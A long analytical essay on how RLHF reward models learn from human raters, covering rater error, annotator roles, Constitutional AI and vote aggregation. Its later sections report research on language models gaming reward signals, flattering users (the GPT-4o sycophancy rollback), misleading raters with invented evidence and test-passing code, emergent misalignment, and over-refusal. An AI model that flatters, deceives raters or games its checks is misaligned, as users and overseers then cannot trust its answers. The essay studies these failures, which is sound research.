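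Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that when people compare video clips of an agent acting over many steps, they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the smaller shortfall from the best possible behavior. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the larger total reward. In a soccer game where only goals earn reward, a clip of a player dribbling towards the goal and a clip of the same player wandering off both total zero, yet people clearly prefer the dribbling. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, the regret model predicted people's preferences better than the usual one, and the rewards they learned with it led to behavior that fitted people's wishes better.

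In principle, a better model of the raters could correct the error in the loan example. Raters would prefer A 70% of the time if A were somewhat better and they all understood both answers, but also if B were better and 70% of them missed the omitted fee. A designer who knew that hurried raters miss 70% of such omissions could treat the same labels as evidence for B.

Human comparisons don't show which choices are errors. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that no one can infer from behavior alone both what someone wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Someone who always takes the stairs may like stairs and choose sensibly, or may love elevators and always do the opposite of what would please her. Every observation fits both descriptions, and they showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't reliably pick out the right one. Designers therefore have to add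 an assumption about which choices are errors. They could learn something about raters' errors by testing them on answers with planted mistakes, but planting a mistake requires someone who already knows the correct answer. On questions of value, people may disagree about whether a given choice was an error at all.

### From backflips to instructions

In Christiano's 2017 experiments with games and simulated robots, raters compared clips lasting one or two seconds and could call a pair a tie or decline to compare it. They kept judging clips of the agent's newest behavior as it trained. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to train a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips. On robot tasks with a known score, agents trained with around 700 comparisons came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the score itself. Results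 on Atari games, with about 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. Raters saw less than 1% of what the agents did.

In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on the raters' choices even outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. The score rewards passing other cars, which an untrained agent almost never does by accident, while the raters also gave credit for getting closer to passing them.

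A clip of a backflip shows a rater nearly everything that matters about a backflip. Her quick choice matches her considered judgment, because studying the clip for another half hour would not change her mind. The backflip results are therefore good evidence that a reward model can learn a goal nobody can write down, but they are not evidence of which judgment it learns when the two differ.

In 2022, OpenAI used the same approach for InstructGPT, a set of language models trained to follow instructions, whose answers can have faults that a rater easily misses. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and OpenAI fitted the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when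 GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Most of these headline results measure agreement with raters' preferences, which the training aimed to increase. The figure for made-up information is a more independent measure, and it suggests that pleasing raters and being accurate improved together, at least on tasks where a rater could compare the answer with the prompt. The OpenAI researchers also noticed that the trained models sometimes hedged too much on simple questions. They suspected that this came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may then have rewarded hedging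 for its own sake. In the loan example they wrongly mark hedging down, and here they may have rewarded it too much, but in both cases the reward model learned from their choices.

Developers have changed much of the InstructGPT recipe. They have replaced part of the human data with judgments from AI systems, and DPO and its many variants have spread through openly published training recipes since late 2023. A growing share of the computing goes to reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Lambert cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, whose reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for the original training on text. He reports that by 2026, a single experiment on how this kind of training scales can take 10,000 to 100,000 hours.

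As developers use programs to grade more of the questions with checkable answers, raters' comparisons matter most on questions where no program can detect the raters' mistakes. This makes it more important to know what a reward model learns from those comparisons.

### Two concepts that fit the same labels

If raters made no mistakes that thirty more minutes of checking would have corrected, a reward model trained on their comparisons could have learned to predict either which answer raters pick or which answer they would endorse after checking. Every label fits both concepts, and the two would give different predictions only on new questions where a quick look misleads people.

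Yudkowsky's worry about tiny smiley faces also applies to concepts learned from examples. Suppose designers label pictures of smiling people as "happiness" and pictures of a cat, a frowning woman and a snowy mountain as something else. He doubted that even a million such pictures would ensure that a system trained on them did not count a microscopic smiley face as happiness, if none of the pictures contained one. Nate Soares also discusses open problems with learning from labeled examples in his paper *The Value Learning Problem*.

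*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this question on existing language models. One of its examples is a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment, all of whom happen to practice family medicine. An assistant that has understood the patient will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned only the coincidence will recommend family doctors.

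The benchmark deliberately reproduces this pattern. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by one imaginary user, who always prefers, for example, AI agents that avoid harm and write formally to agents that are fair and write informally. The value and the surface feature therefore predict the user's choices equally well. The researchers then swap the pairing and ask the model whether the user would choose an agent that avoids harm and writes informally or one that is fair and writes formally. The values come from two established lists in ethics and psychology, and the surface features come from a list that crowdworkers had rated for shallowness.

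Across nine models, answers followed the deeper value only 30% of the time, and every model scored below the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value helped somewhat, but they still scored under 50%.

The benchmark tests what a model infers from examples in its prompt. Fitting a reward model to thousands of comparisons is a different process and may generalize differently. The choices also don't prove that the user cared about harm rather than formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues count the value as the right answer because people, when asked, can tell the two kinds of preference apart. They borrow the distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separated the desires a person wants to have from those they merely have. Similarly, an alcoholic may want a drink and wish he didn't, and a list of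 his purchases would not reveal that wish.

The ambiguity is greatest when the raters are right. Once the data include mistakes that the raters missed, the labels better fit the concept of what raters pick, given the usual formula. In the loan example, a reward model that gives A a lead of 0.85 has an average loss of 0.61 per comparison, compared with 1.64 for one that gives B the lead that thirty-minute raters would give it. Even if the reward model could detect the missing fee, fitting would teach it to ignore the fee when scoring answers of this kind, because the raters did.

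The strength of this pull depends on how common such cases are. If raters miss something in one comparison in fifty, a concept that ignores their mistakes fits the comparisons nearly as well as one that reproduces them. Which concept the reward model learns may then depend on which is easier to reach from its starting point. Since it started as a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, it may already have had a good representation of what people value.

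### Does a language model already know what people value?

JD Pressman, writing as jdp (2025), argued in *JDP Reviews IABIED*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that what Bostrom called the value-loading problem "has basically been solved". The problem is how to get human values into an AI system before it is too powerful to correct. Pressman thinks we have a reasonable way to get a good representation of human value judgment into a machine and to have the machine judge or act by it.

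Pressman's argument depends on when an AI comes to understand human concepts. Bostrom imagined programmers who write a goal such as "make us happy" into an AI and get the words wrong. Once superintelligent, the AI may understand what they meant, but its goal is already the one they wrote. Pressman thinks this scenario assumes that nobody will have a usable representation of happiness until it is too late to use it. A language model trained on human writing, however, has a fairly subtle notion of happiness, cruelty or politeness before anyone collects any comparisons, so the comparisons only have to select a concept the model already has.

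If he is right, it helps explain why a few tens of thousands of rankings changed InstructGPT's behavior on so many kinds of request. A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues also supports his view. They trained a language model on several thousand examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave people, though the training data contained nothing about enslavement. The most likely explanation is that the model already had a broad notion of bad character and that narrow training was enough to select it. Training on good examples could presumably select a broad notion of good character in the same way.

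Several critics replied that a machine can know people's values without sharing them. A system whose goal is to make paperclips could predict our moral judgments exactly and go on making paperclips. Others pointed to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a trained model to do what its training discouraged. If a clever prompt can override a model's values, they argued, the model has not internalized them and has at most a weak preference for acting well.

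Pressman conceded that "solved" was probably an overstatement and that he should not have written "internalize". He pointed out that he could describe the values of people he disagrees with, and that such a description is already useful because other parts of a system can consult it. He was impressed that a problem nobody could see how to solve even in principle had become merely tricky.

The difference between knowing human values and sharing them matters less for a reward model than for the system it trains, because a reward model only has to judge. But the debate mostly overlooked another difficulty, which is that a language model that represents what people value also represents what people fall for. Human writing is full of swindlers, flattered customers and voters who regret their choice, so a model trained on it can probably predict a hurried rater's judgments at least as well as a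 careful rater's. Both kinds of judgment are represented from the start, and the comparisons have to select between them. If hurried raters make the comparisons, their labels will fit hurried judgment better than careful judgment.

Pressman also doubts that a good representation would survive hard optimization. In one of his projects, a language model trained on another model's judgments learned to repeat the word "yes", because this made the judge answer yes to any question. Reward models also sometimes give their highest scores to meaningless strings of text, as jdp remarks in the discussion under his review. A system that searches widely for high-scoring actions would tend to find such errors. The penalty for drift in the RLHF objective limits how far training can go, which keeps today's models away from most of them.

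Pressman himself stresses that the limit in the loan example also applies on a larger scale. A reward model has to know its subject well enough to tell a good plan from one that merely looks good. A faithful copy of human judgment would fail on a superintelligent planner's plans for the same reason that a one-minute rater overlooks the missing fee, and giving the copy thirty minutes might not help. He concludes that such a planner needs a better-than-human model of human values, which would have to improve itself starting from the human one. That requires knowing how to extend human values to situations that people have never faced. He points out that people don't reliably do this themselves, so it is unclear how to do it or whether anyone can. He adds that observations will correct a system's mistaken beliefs about physics, but nothing similar will correct a system that drifts away from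 human values.

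## Whose judgment the ratings express

When a rater picks the warmer of two replies, she may be reporting what she likes or guessing what her employer or most users would like. The reward model gets the same label in each case. Whose judgment the model copies therefore depends on how the company hired her, what it told her to do, and how it handles her disagreements with its staff.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers seldom say what role they intend raters to play, and that a design that suits one role can undermine another. He calls the possible roles extension, evidence and authority. To help distinguish them, he asks whether it is offensive for an assistant to repeat the offensive words in a popular song.

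### Clerks, witnesses and voters

Under extension, the designers already have a view about the song, or would form one if they looked, but they don't have time to look at every case. Raters apply the designers' view for them. The company should hire people who are likely to answer as the designers would, and ask them something like which reply best fits company policy. It can check their answers against gold-standard labels, which the designers prepared in advance. If raters split over the song, the company can take the majority verdict and treat the rest as noise, since it assumes that there is a single view to recover. If the designers think the raters got the song wrong, they have no reason to defer to them.

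If ratings are treated as evidence, raters are consulted because they know something the designers don't. Sometimes they know a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct. The company should then look for experts and ask them what is true, given what they know. Agreement among raters is a good sign, and a majority verdict is defensible because the majority of a large group of independent judges, each right more often than wrong, will rarely be wrong. Sometimes raters know how their community thinks. Coyne treats the song question as this kind of case, since he thinks community standards settle what is offensive. The company then needs a representative sample, or people who are unusually good at judging public opinion, and should ask them whether the community would take offense. It shouldn't worry when raters disagree, because the community may disagree too, and a label recording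 that 60% of raters objected is better than a simple yes.

When raters serve as an authority, they are more like voters, or what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Their choices give the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not they have found the correct answer. The company should draw them at random from the population and ask them for a decision, for instance whether the system should be able to repeat the words at all. Checking their choices against an answer key or measuring their agreement isn't sensible, because the raters aren't trying to match anything. How to combine their votes is a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but a minority that loses every vote has a complaint. A lone contractor has no authority of this kind, which requires a representative group and a company that agrees to be bound by its decisions.

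The tests for indirect normativity give different results for each role. Witnesses pass the first test, since designers who consult them are trying to find out something they don't know. Witnesses are also the only raters whose labels the designers have reason to correct without simply imposing their own view. A witness who was tired or overlooked the annual fee on a loan gave weaker evidence than a careful one. Ordinary RLHF makes no such correction, though it could if the raters are witnesses. If they are witnesses to community opinion, the target is still only what the community thinks today, as in a poll. Voters also pass the first test, but they fail the test of idealization because their actual choice is what counts. The raters' role makes little difference to the other two tests, on new implications and changing views.

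### Delegates with an answer key

RLHF is harder to count as indirect normativity when the raters only apply rules that the designers wrote. Suppose a company writes forty pages of guidance, including a rule that the assistant must never quote a slur. It tests applicants on a hundred comparisons that the designers have already marked, hires those who match on at least ninety, and drops anyone whose later answers drift from the guidance. These raters produce ten thousand labels, and the resulting model refuses to quote a song that contains a slur. This looks like direct specification, because nobody in the process found out anything about slurs. The designers made the decision and paid the raters to convert it into a form that a training algorithm can use.

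OpenAI's InstructGPT came close to this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, chose their contractors with a screening test. They compared applicants' rankings of answers and flags for sensitive content with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff, according to Coyne. They also scored applicants' replies to sensitive prompts. Once the work began, the researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room.

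Developers also set the order of priorities, and changed it. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis 2025), a survey of what developers have published about their training, notes that raters had to put helpfulness to the user first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders in training and evaluation without changing her mind.

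Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model with the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the raters and the researchers, and not with human values more broadly. Coyne classifies the project as extension.

Still, the instructions left a lot open. Raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which gave them little help in comparing two replies to a panicking speaker. An applicant could also disagree with the researchers on a quarter of the test and still pass. And the chat room existed because raters kept meeting cases that the researchers had not thought about. Answering raters' questions about these cases was closer to making a new judgment than to repeating a rule, and the researchers may have learned what they thought by having to answer.

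Coyne objects that instructions this thin don't tell a rater whether to apply company policy, her own sense of harm or the standards of her community. Different raters will probably do different things, so the labels will mix answers to several questions. He suggests that this may partly explain why raters in many projects agree so little. Ouyang and colleagues did find, in a preliminary experiment, that raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. So the model had not just learned the quirks of its own raters, but it may still have learned the researchers' priorities.

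Whether RLHF with clerks is direct specification depends on whether the company only corrects the clerks or can also be corrected by them. The company that asked hotel managers in Osaka about politeness could learn from them that it had been wrong, but not if it corrected them whenever they departed from its own idea of politeness. The hundred-item answer key works in this second way, and so did InstructGPT's screening on questions where the researchers had a view. Where they had none, the raters used their own judgment. A single RLHF project can therefore be direct specification on slurs and something looser on tone.

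Other developers gave raters more freedom. In a large RLHF project published in 2022, Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It did not filter them by agreement with its researchers, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne counts this as evidence, though he notes that Anthropic also ran a chat channel for hard cases, which let the researchers' judgments influence the ratings. He also counts a 2022 DeepMind project in which raters checked whether answers broke rules such as a ban on financial advice. That seems generous, because DeepMind supplied the rules, and the rules are direct specification.

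### When a text and an AI grader replace most raters

Some methods have an AI system do most of the comparing. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, the human contribution includes a list of principles, and Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, describes how they are used. A model first gives a bad answer, such as agreeing to help someone burn down his house for the insurance. Developers then prompt it to say what is harmful about the answer, using one of the principles as a guide, and to write a better answer. They do this four times and train the model on the result. A language model also replaces human raters in judging which answers are less harmful.

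OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" uses written safety policies in a similar way. A model receives a problematic request together with the relevant policy and writes an answer. A separate judge model assesses the answer and the reasoning behind it against the same policy, and OpenAI then trains the main model on the outcome.

Human judgment enters these methods in at least three places. First, people choose the principles. Anthropic's researchers said they picked their original sixteen or so in an ad hoc way, and later drew on sources as different as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Second, people wrote the training data from which the grader learned what words like "cruel" mean, so how it applies a principle depends on how millions of people used those words. Coyne therefore thinks Constitutional AI mixes extension, in the choice of principles,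 with evidence or authority in their application. Third, developers revise the principles after seeing how the trained model behaves, and Anthropic says it arrived at many of them by trial and error.

Some principles given to a grader are a return to the rule lists that Bostrom gave up on. "Do not offer financial advice" would be direct specification whether a person or a machine applied it. But one of Anthropic's principles asks for the response that is "as harmless and ethical as possible", and adds that it should be wise. This leaves the grader to work out what is ethical, much as Dale and Saad's narrower kind of indirect normativity picks out values through a moral notion. In this respect, a grader with a vague principle comes closer to indirect normativity than a person following a detailed handbook. However, the grader applies a language model's idea of what is ethical, and the designers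 still decide whether to keep the result.

Other groups have changed who writes the text. In Collective Constitutional AI, researchers choose a group of people to represent the public, and that group selects the principles, so the grader applies the public's judgment instead of the company's. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model reads human comparisons and infers principles that would explain them. This at least lets people see what their raters have been rewarding.

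Outsiders can only partly tell how common all this is. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents on six families of models from five companies, up to OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Developers relied increasingly on data from models, and Meta said that models had generated most of the training data for Llama 3, from 2024. People were still involved. Anthropic's May 2025 document on Claude 4 mentions outside platforms that hire workers for tasks such as choosing between model outputs. Beyond that, the 2025 documents give little detail. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has published nothing further on how it hires or screens raters, and for GPT-5 it says it trained the models to follow its own safety policies. Chalkidis found no figures for how many human comparisons OpenAI or Anthropic collected for their later models.

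Coyne's roles are hard to apply to a recent system because less is published about its raters. The InstructGPT paper gives enough detail to show that its raters were mostly clerks. The Claude 4 document states that workers choose between outputs, but not whether anyone checks their choices against an answer key. Chalkidis found no statement of who picked the goals for half of the projects he surveyed, and he concludes that it was most likely the development teams, acting for their companies.

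### Sixty raters against forty

Coyne thinks the way to combine labels should depend on the raters' role. The Bradley-Terry formula, which is often used in practice, combines them the same way whether the raters act as clerks, witnesses or voters.

Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that her partner is cheating. Reply A says to tell her today. Reply B sets out what to consider and leaves the choice to the user. Reply C declines to discuss it. Of 100 raters, 60 like direct advice and rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40 think direct advice is reckless here and rank them B, C, A. Every rater compares every pair.

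| Pair | Raters who pick the first | Raters who pick the second |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60 | 40 |
| A or C | 60 | 40 |
| B or C | 100 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to both B and C. But B wins 140 comparisons in total, against 120 for A and 40 for C, and B gets the highest reward.

This happens because the best fit predicts the same number of wins for each reply as the reply really had. A reply with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the rewards must rank the replies by total wins. If C's reward is 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. With those rewards, the formula predicts that raters will choose B over A 58% of the time, although 60% of them chose A. Reinforcement learning then enlarges the gap, as it did with the loans. If the starting model gives each reply equally often and the penalty for drift is weak (β at 0.1), the trained model gives B about 95%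 of the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds in general, assuming unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and pairs that developers draw uniformly at random. The learned rewards then rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. In its usual version, a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks lower. Here that gives 140, 120 and 40 again.

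B is a reasonable result, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. But it depends to an odd degree on choices that no rater made. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A wins by 60 to 40. A also wins if the developers show A and B together more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The majority can also make A win by lying. If 21 of the 60 pretend to think B worse than C, B drops to 119 wins and A has the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in real RLHF have this incentive to lie.

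Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American aid for students from poor families. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grants less. Suppose that, out of 100 students, 80 each lose 1 point of benefit from the information and 20 each gain 10. The average student gains 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning the grants. The researchers proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit. CEV would take the strength of people's wishes into account, but comparisons alone don't contain the information needed to do that.

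CEV would also treat the cheating question differently. All 100 raters think B is better than C, so their wishes cohere there and the AI could act on them. They disagree about whether A is better than B. Under CEV, if the two groups would still disagree after learning more and talking it over for years, the AI would not impose either answer. An ordinary reward model can't leave the matter open, because it has to give each reply a number.

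A modified reward model can come a little closer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a range of scores, with a wide range reflecting disagreement. They used Anthropic's 2022 data, where raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, and the reward model isn't told which. On a set of jailbreak prompts, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom end of its range, one version of the new model did this 13% of the time and was almost as good at picking out helpful answers (66% against 68%). Under this method, an answer scores well only if it looks acceptable on nearly every reading of the labels. This is somewhat like CEV's demand for coherence, although the labels still record raters' actual, quick judgments.

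### Should people's actual choices bind?

Suppose an AI reliably predicted that after ten years of reflection the 40 would come to prefer plain advice. Anyone who thinks of raters as witnesses should be tempted to let the AI act on this prediction, since a better-informed witness is a better witness. Someone who thinks of them as voters should not be, just as a judge can't set aside an election because she is sure that the voters would have chosen differently if they had read more. The losers accept the result because these people voted, and a forecast of how they would have voted doesn't give the losers that reason to accept it.

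In Coyne's terms, an idealized judgment has force because of its content, while an authority's decision has force because of who made it. The more an AI idealizes people, the less the result is their decision. This objection would apply even if the AI's extrapolation were perfect.

This is a weak defense of RLHF in its present form, though. According to Chalkidis, 53% of InstructGPT's raters were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a university degree. The public did not choose them, and OpenAI never agreed to be bound by their judgments. Coyne warns that a company can shed responsibility by describing its raters as independent while controlling what they say. He also sees an advantage in extension, because the company remains plainly answerable for its product. Companies also have a legitimate interest in how their assistants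 talk, and he sees no moral need to consult anyone else about whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral.

A judgment can have authority and also be the result of reflection. Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives with juries, whose verdicts we have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are a random selection of citizens. Jurors hear the evidence and argue before they vote. If a representative panel spent a week on the question of plain advice, its members would reach a considered judgment themselves, so nobody would need to extrapolate one. This would be much slower than RLHF and could settle only a few questions.

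According to Coyne, whether raters should be treated as witnesses or as voters depends on whether the question has an answer that doesn't depend on what people think. Bostrom's worry that we may be wrong about morality makes sense only if moral questions have such answers, at least to some degree, so anyone who shares it has to treat raters as witnesses on those questions. People who think there is nothing to be wrong about can treat raters as voters, but they have less reason to want indirect normativity.

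### Preferences as the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues think that both sides of this dispute aim at the wrong thing. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and those preferences change with circumstances. Some changes are improvements, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond, and an AI could allow for these by aiming at informed preferences. But when people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or take up a new way of life, neither the earlier nor the later preference is the informed one. An AI that aims at someone's preferences then has to choose between the two, and may push the person towards the one it chooses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention CEV as one attempt to aim at something better, but find it far from clear how to put it into practice.

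They also argue that raters in RLHF mostly don't report preferences. A judge at a dog show can rank a poodle first without wanting a poodle. Similarly, a rater who says which answer follows the instructions better is judging how good each one is as an answer of that kind, which has little to do with what she would like for herself. On this view, a machine can learn a standard from her ratings, and the proper target is the standard for the system's role, such as that of a good assistant. The people the system affects should negotiate that standard.

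The difference matters when developers combine ratings. Most users, if asked, will say they would enjoy an assistant that writes out copyrighted stories. Their answers may fairly measure their enjoyment, but they don't settle whether the assistant should do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, and that judgments about harm should sometimes count for more when they come from the people who could suffer it, who also tend to know more about it.

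If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, RLHF has more in common with indirect normativity than its usual description suggests, because the ratings point to a standard that the raters could get wrong. But this describes what the ratings are for, and training still fits the model to whatever the raters chose, including their shared mistakes. Standards for a role can also be mistaken, as the once widely accepted standard for a good wife was. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems with limited roles instead of one that rules everything, which would limit the damage from a bad standard but wouldn't show anyone that it was bad.

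### Improving without an ideal

Pattison would not count RLHF's lack of idealization as a defect. He borrows the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory from political philosophy. Ideal theory, in the tradition of John Rawls, first works out what a perfectly just society would be like and then asks how to approach it. Non-ideal theory, which Pattison associates with Amartya Sen and others, starts from present injustices and reduces them one at a time. He considers RLHF non-ideal because raters only compare answers, developers fix failures as they appear, and the models become less harmful without anyone describing a perfect model.

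The standard objection to improving step by step is that someone who always walks uphill may end up on a low peak and never reach the high one. Pattison replies that people who agree on justice in the abstract disagree once they have to spell it out, and that any ideal for AI will change as AI changes society. He prefers to think of a pit with many ways out. Researchers spend most of their effort on the worst outputs, and models trained for too long to avoid harm begin to refuse everything. He takes these refusals as a sign that the models have learned what to avoid but not what to aim for.

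Pattison's argument is a stronger objection to writing down an ideal than to indirect normativity, which Bostrom proposed because nobody can write one down. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) doesn't describe a perfect society either, but it does assume that reflection leads to something better. Pattison argues that developers can make progress without knowing where they will end up.

That case is strongest where nearly everyone can tell which response is better. A rater doesn't need a theory of justice or extra time to think to see that an assistant shouldn't help with arson. The improvements that Pattison cites, such as less toxic speech, are mostly of this kind. He allows that ideals may matter again for long-term planning, for duties to do good and for alignment across cultures. A rater who compares two twenty-year plans for a city's water supply can say which one reads better, but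 she may have no idea which would turn out better for the city.

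## How far ratings differ from considered judgment

To measure how far quick ratings fall short of considered judgment, researchers need a considered judgment to compare them with. For a question about a city's water supply, getting one could take twenty years. Researchers have therefore mostly used questions that a program can check, or that careful people have already settled without a time limit, and counted how often raters get them wrong. The resulting numbers are reliable, but nearly all of them measure mistakes about facts.

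### Agreeing with the user

An assistant is sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When asked whether it was sure of an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models are now old, but the researchers also examined whether people's ratings were a cause.

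"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 comparisons from 2022 in which Anthropic's crowdworkers judged which of two replies was more helpful. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was friendlier, more truthful or closer to the user's own views. A statistical model estimated how much each feature, taken alone, raised the chance that a rater would pick a reply. No feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features with the largest effects, but truthfulness also made raters more likely to pick a reply.

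In another of their experiments, crowdworkers compared two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The experiment used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that reading in the dark makes people go blind. Five workers judged each pair without internet access or other ways to check the facts. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated more plausible. Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on human comparisons, scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It scored agreement above an explained correction on 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

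The researchers made the test deliberately severe by generating 4,096 replies that agreed with each misconception and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions, so the replies weren't flattering them. Those who chose wrongly probably did so because they couldn't tell which reply was true.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its reward model, but two kinds decreased when the researchers sampled up to 32 replies from another model and used the same reward model to pick the best. Some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning began, so RLHF cannot be its only source.

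Later work makes the raters look somewhat better. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) regraded three collections of comparisons, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. One came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers to their own questions. Preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Some raters may therefore have picked the agreeable answer because the user was right.

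Users who rate replies to their own messages are in a different position from paid raters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. In two posts, OpenAI explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

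The GPT-4o episode is the closest thing to a natural experiment comparing quick and considered verdicts. Each click recorded a user's reaction to a single reply, while the complaints came from people who had used the model for several days and compared notes. The two groups may have been different people, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. Still, direct feedback from users pushed the model towards behavior that many users objected to once they saw the pattern.

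### More convincing but no more correct

Raters can also reward a model for arguing well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to choose the correct answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,700 words, so a rater reading at an ordinary speed could finish about a fifth of one in that time. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts in both tasks.

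The raters judged answers to 250 questions on each task, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because their raters tended to write only a few simple tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings.

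| Setting in Wen and colleagues | Rise in approval after RLHF | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

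The raters put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. The difference was in the answers. One defended a false claim about the funding of open-access journals with an invented quotation full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. One program written after RLHF passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set and usually failed its rater's tests at once. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

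Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and disputed how much of this effect ordinary RLHF would produce. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training software cut each story to its first 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story. A model without enough information can only guess and then argue well for its guess, and in their rerun the model being trained learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

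They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and full stories for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text caused most of the failure to learn. Accuracy must have stopped falling because of the other changes, such as the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning, which they didn't test separately. They had computing time to repeat only one of the three settings, and they didn't rerun the study with human raters.

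The original researchers responded to the critique in its LessWrong version, *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*. They pointed out that popular training software often truncates text, and said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real people don't have time to check long articles. One reader replied that the experiment now belongs among those with a deliberately flawed setup, although its 2024 paper had presented it as standard practice.

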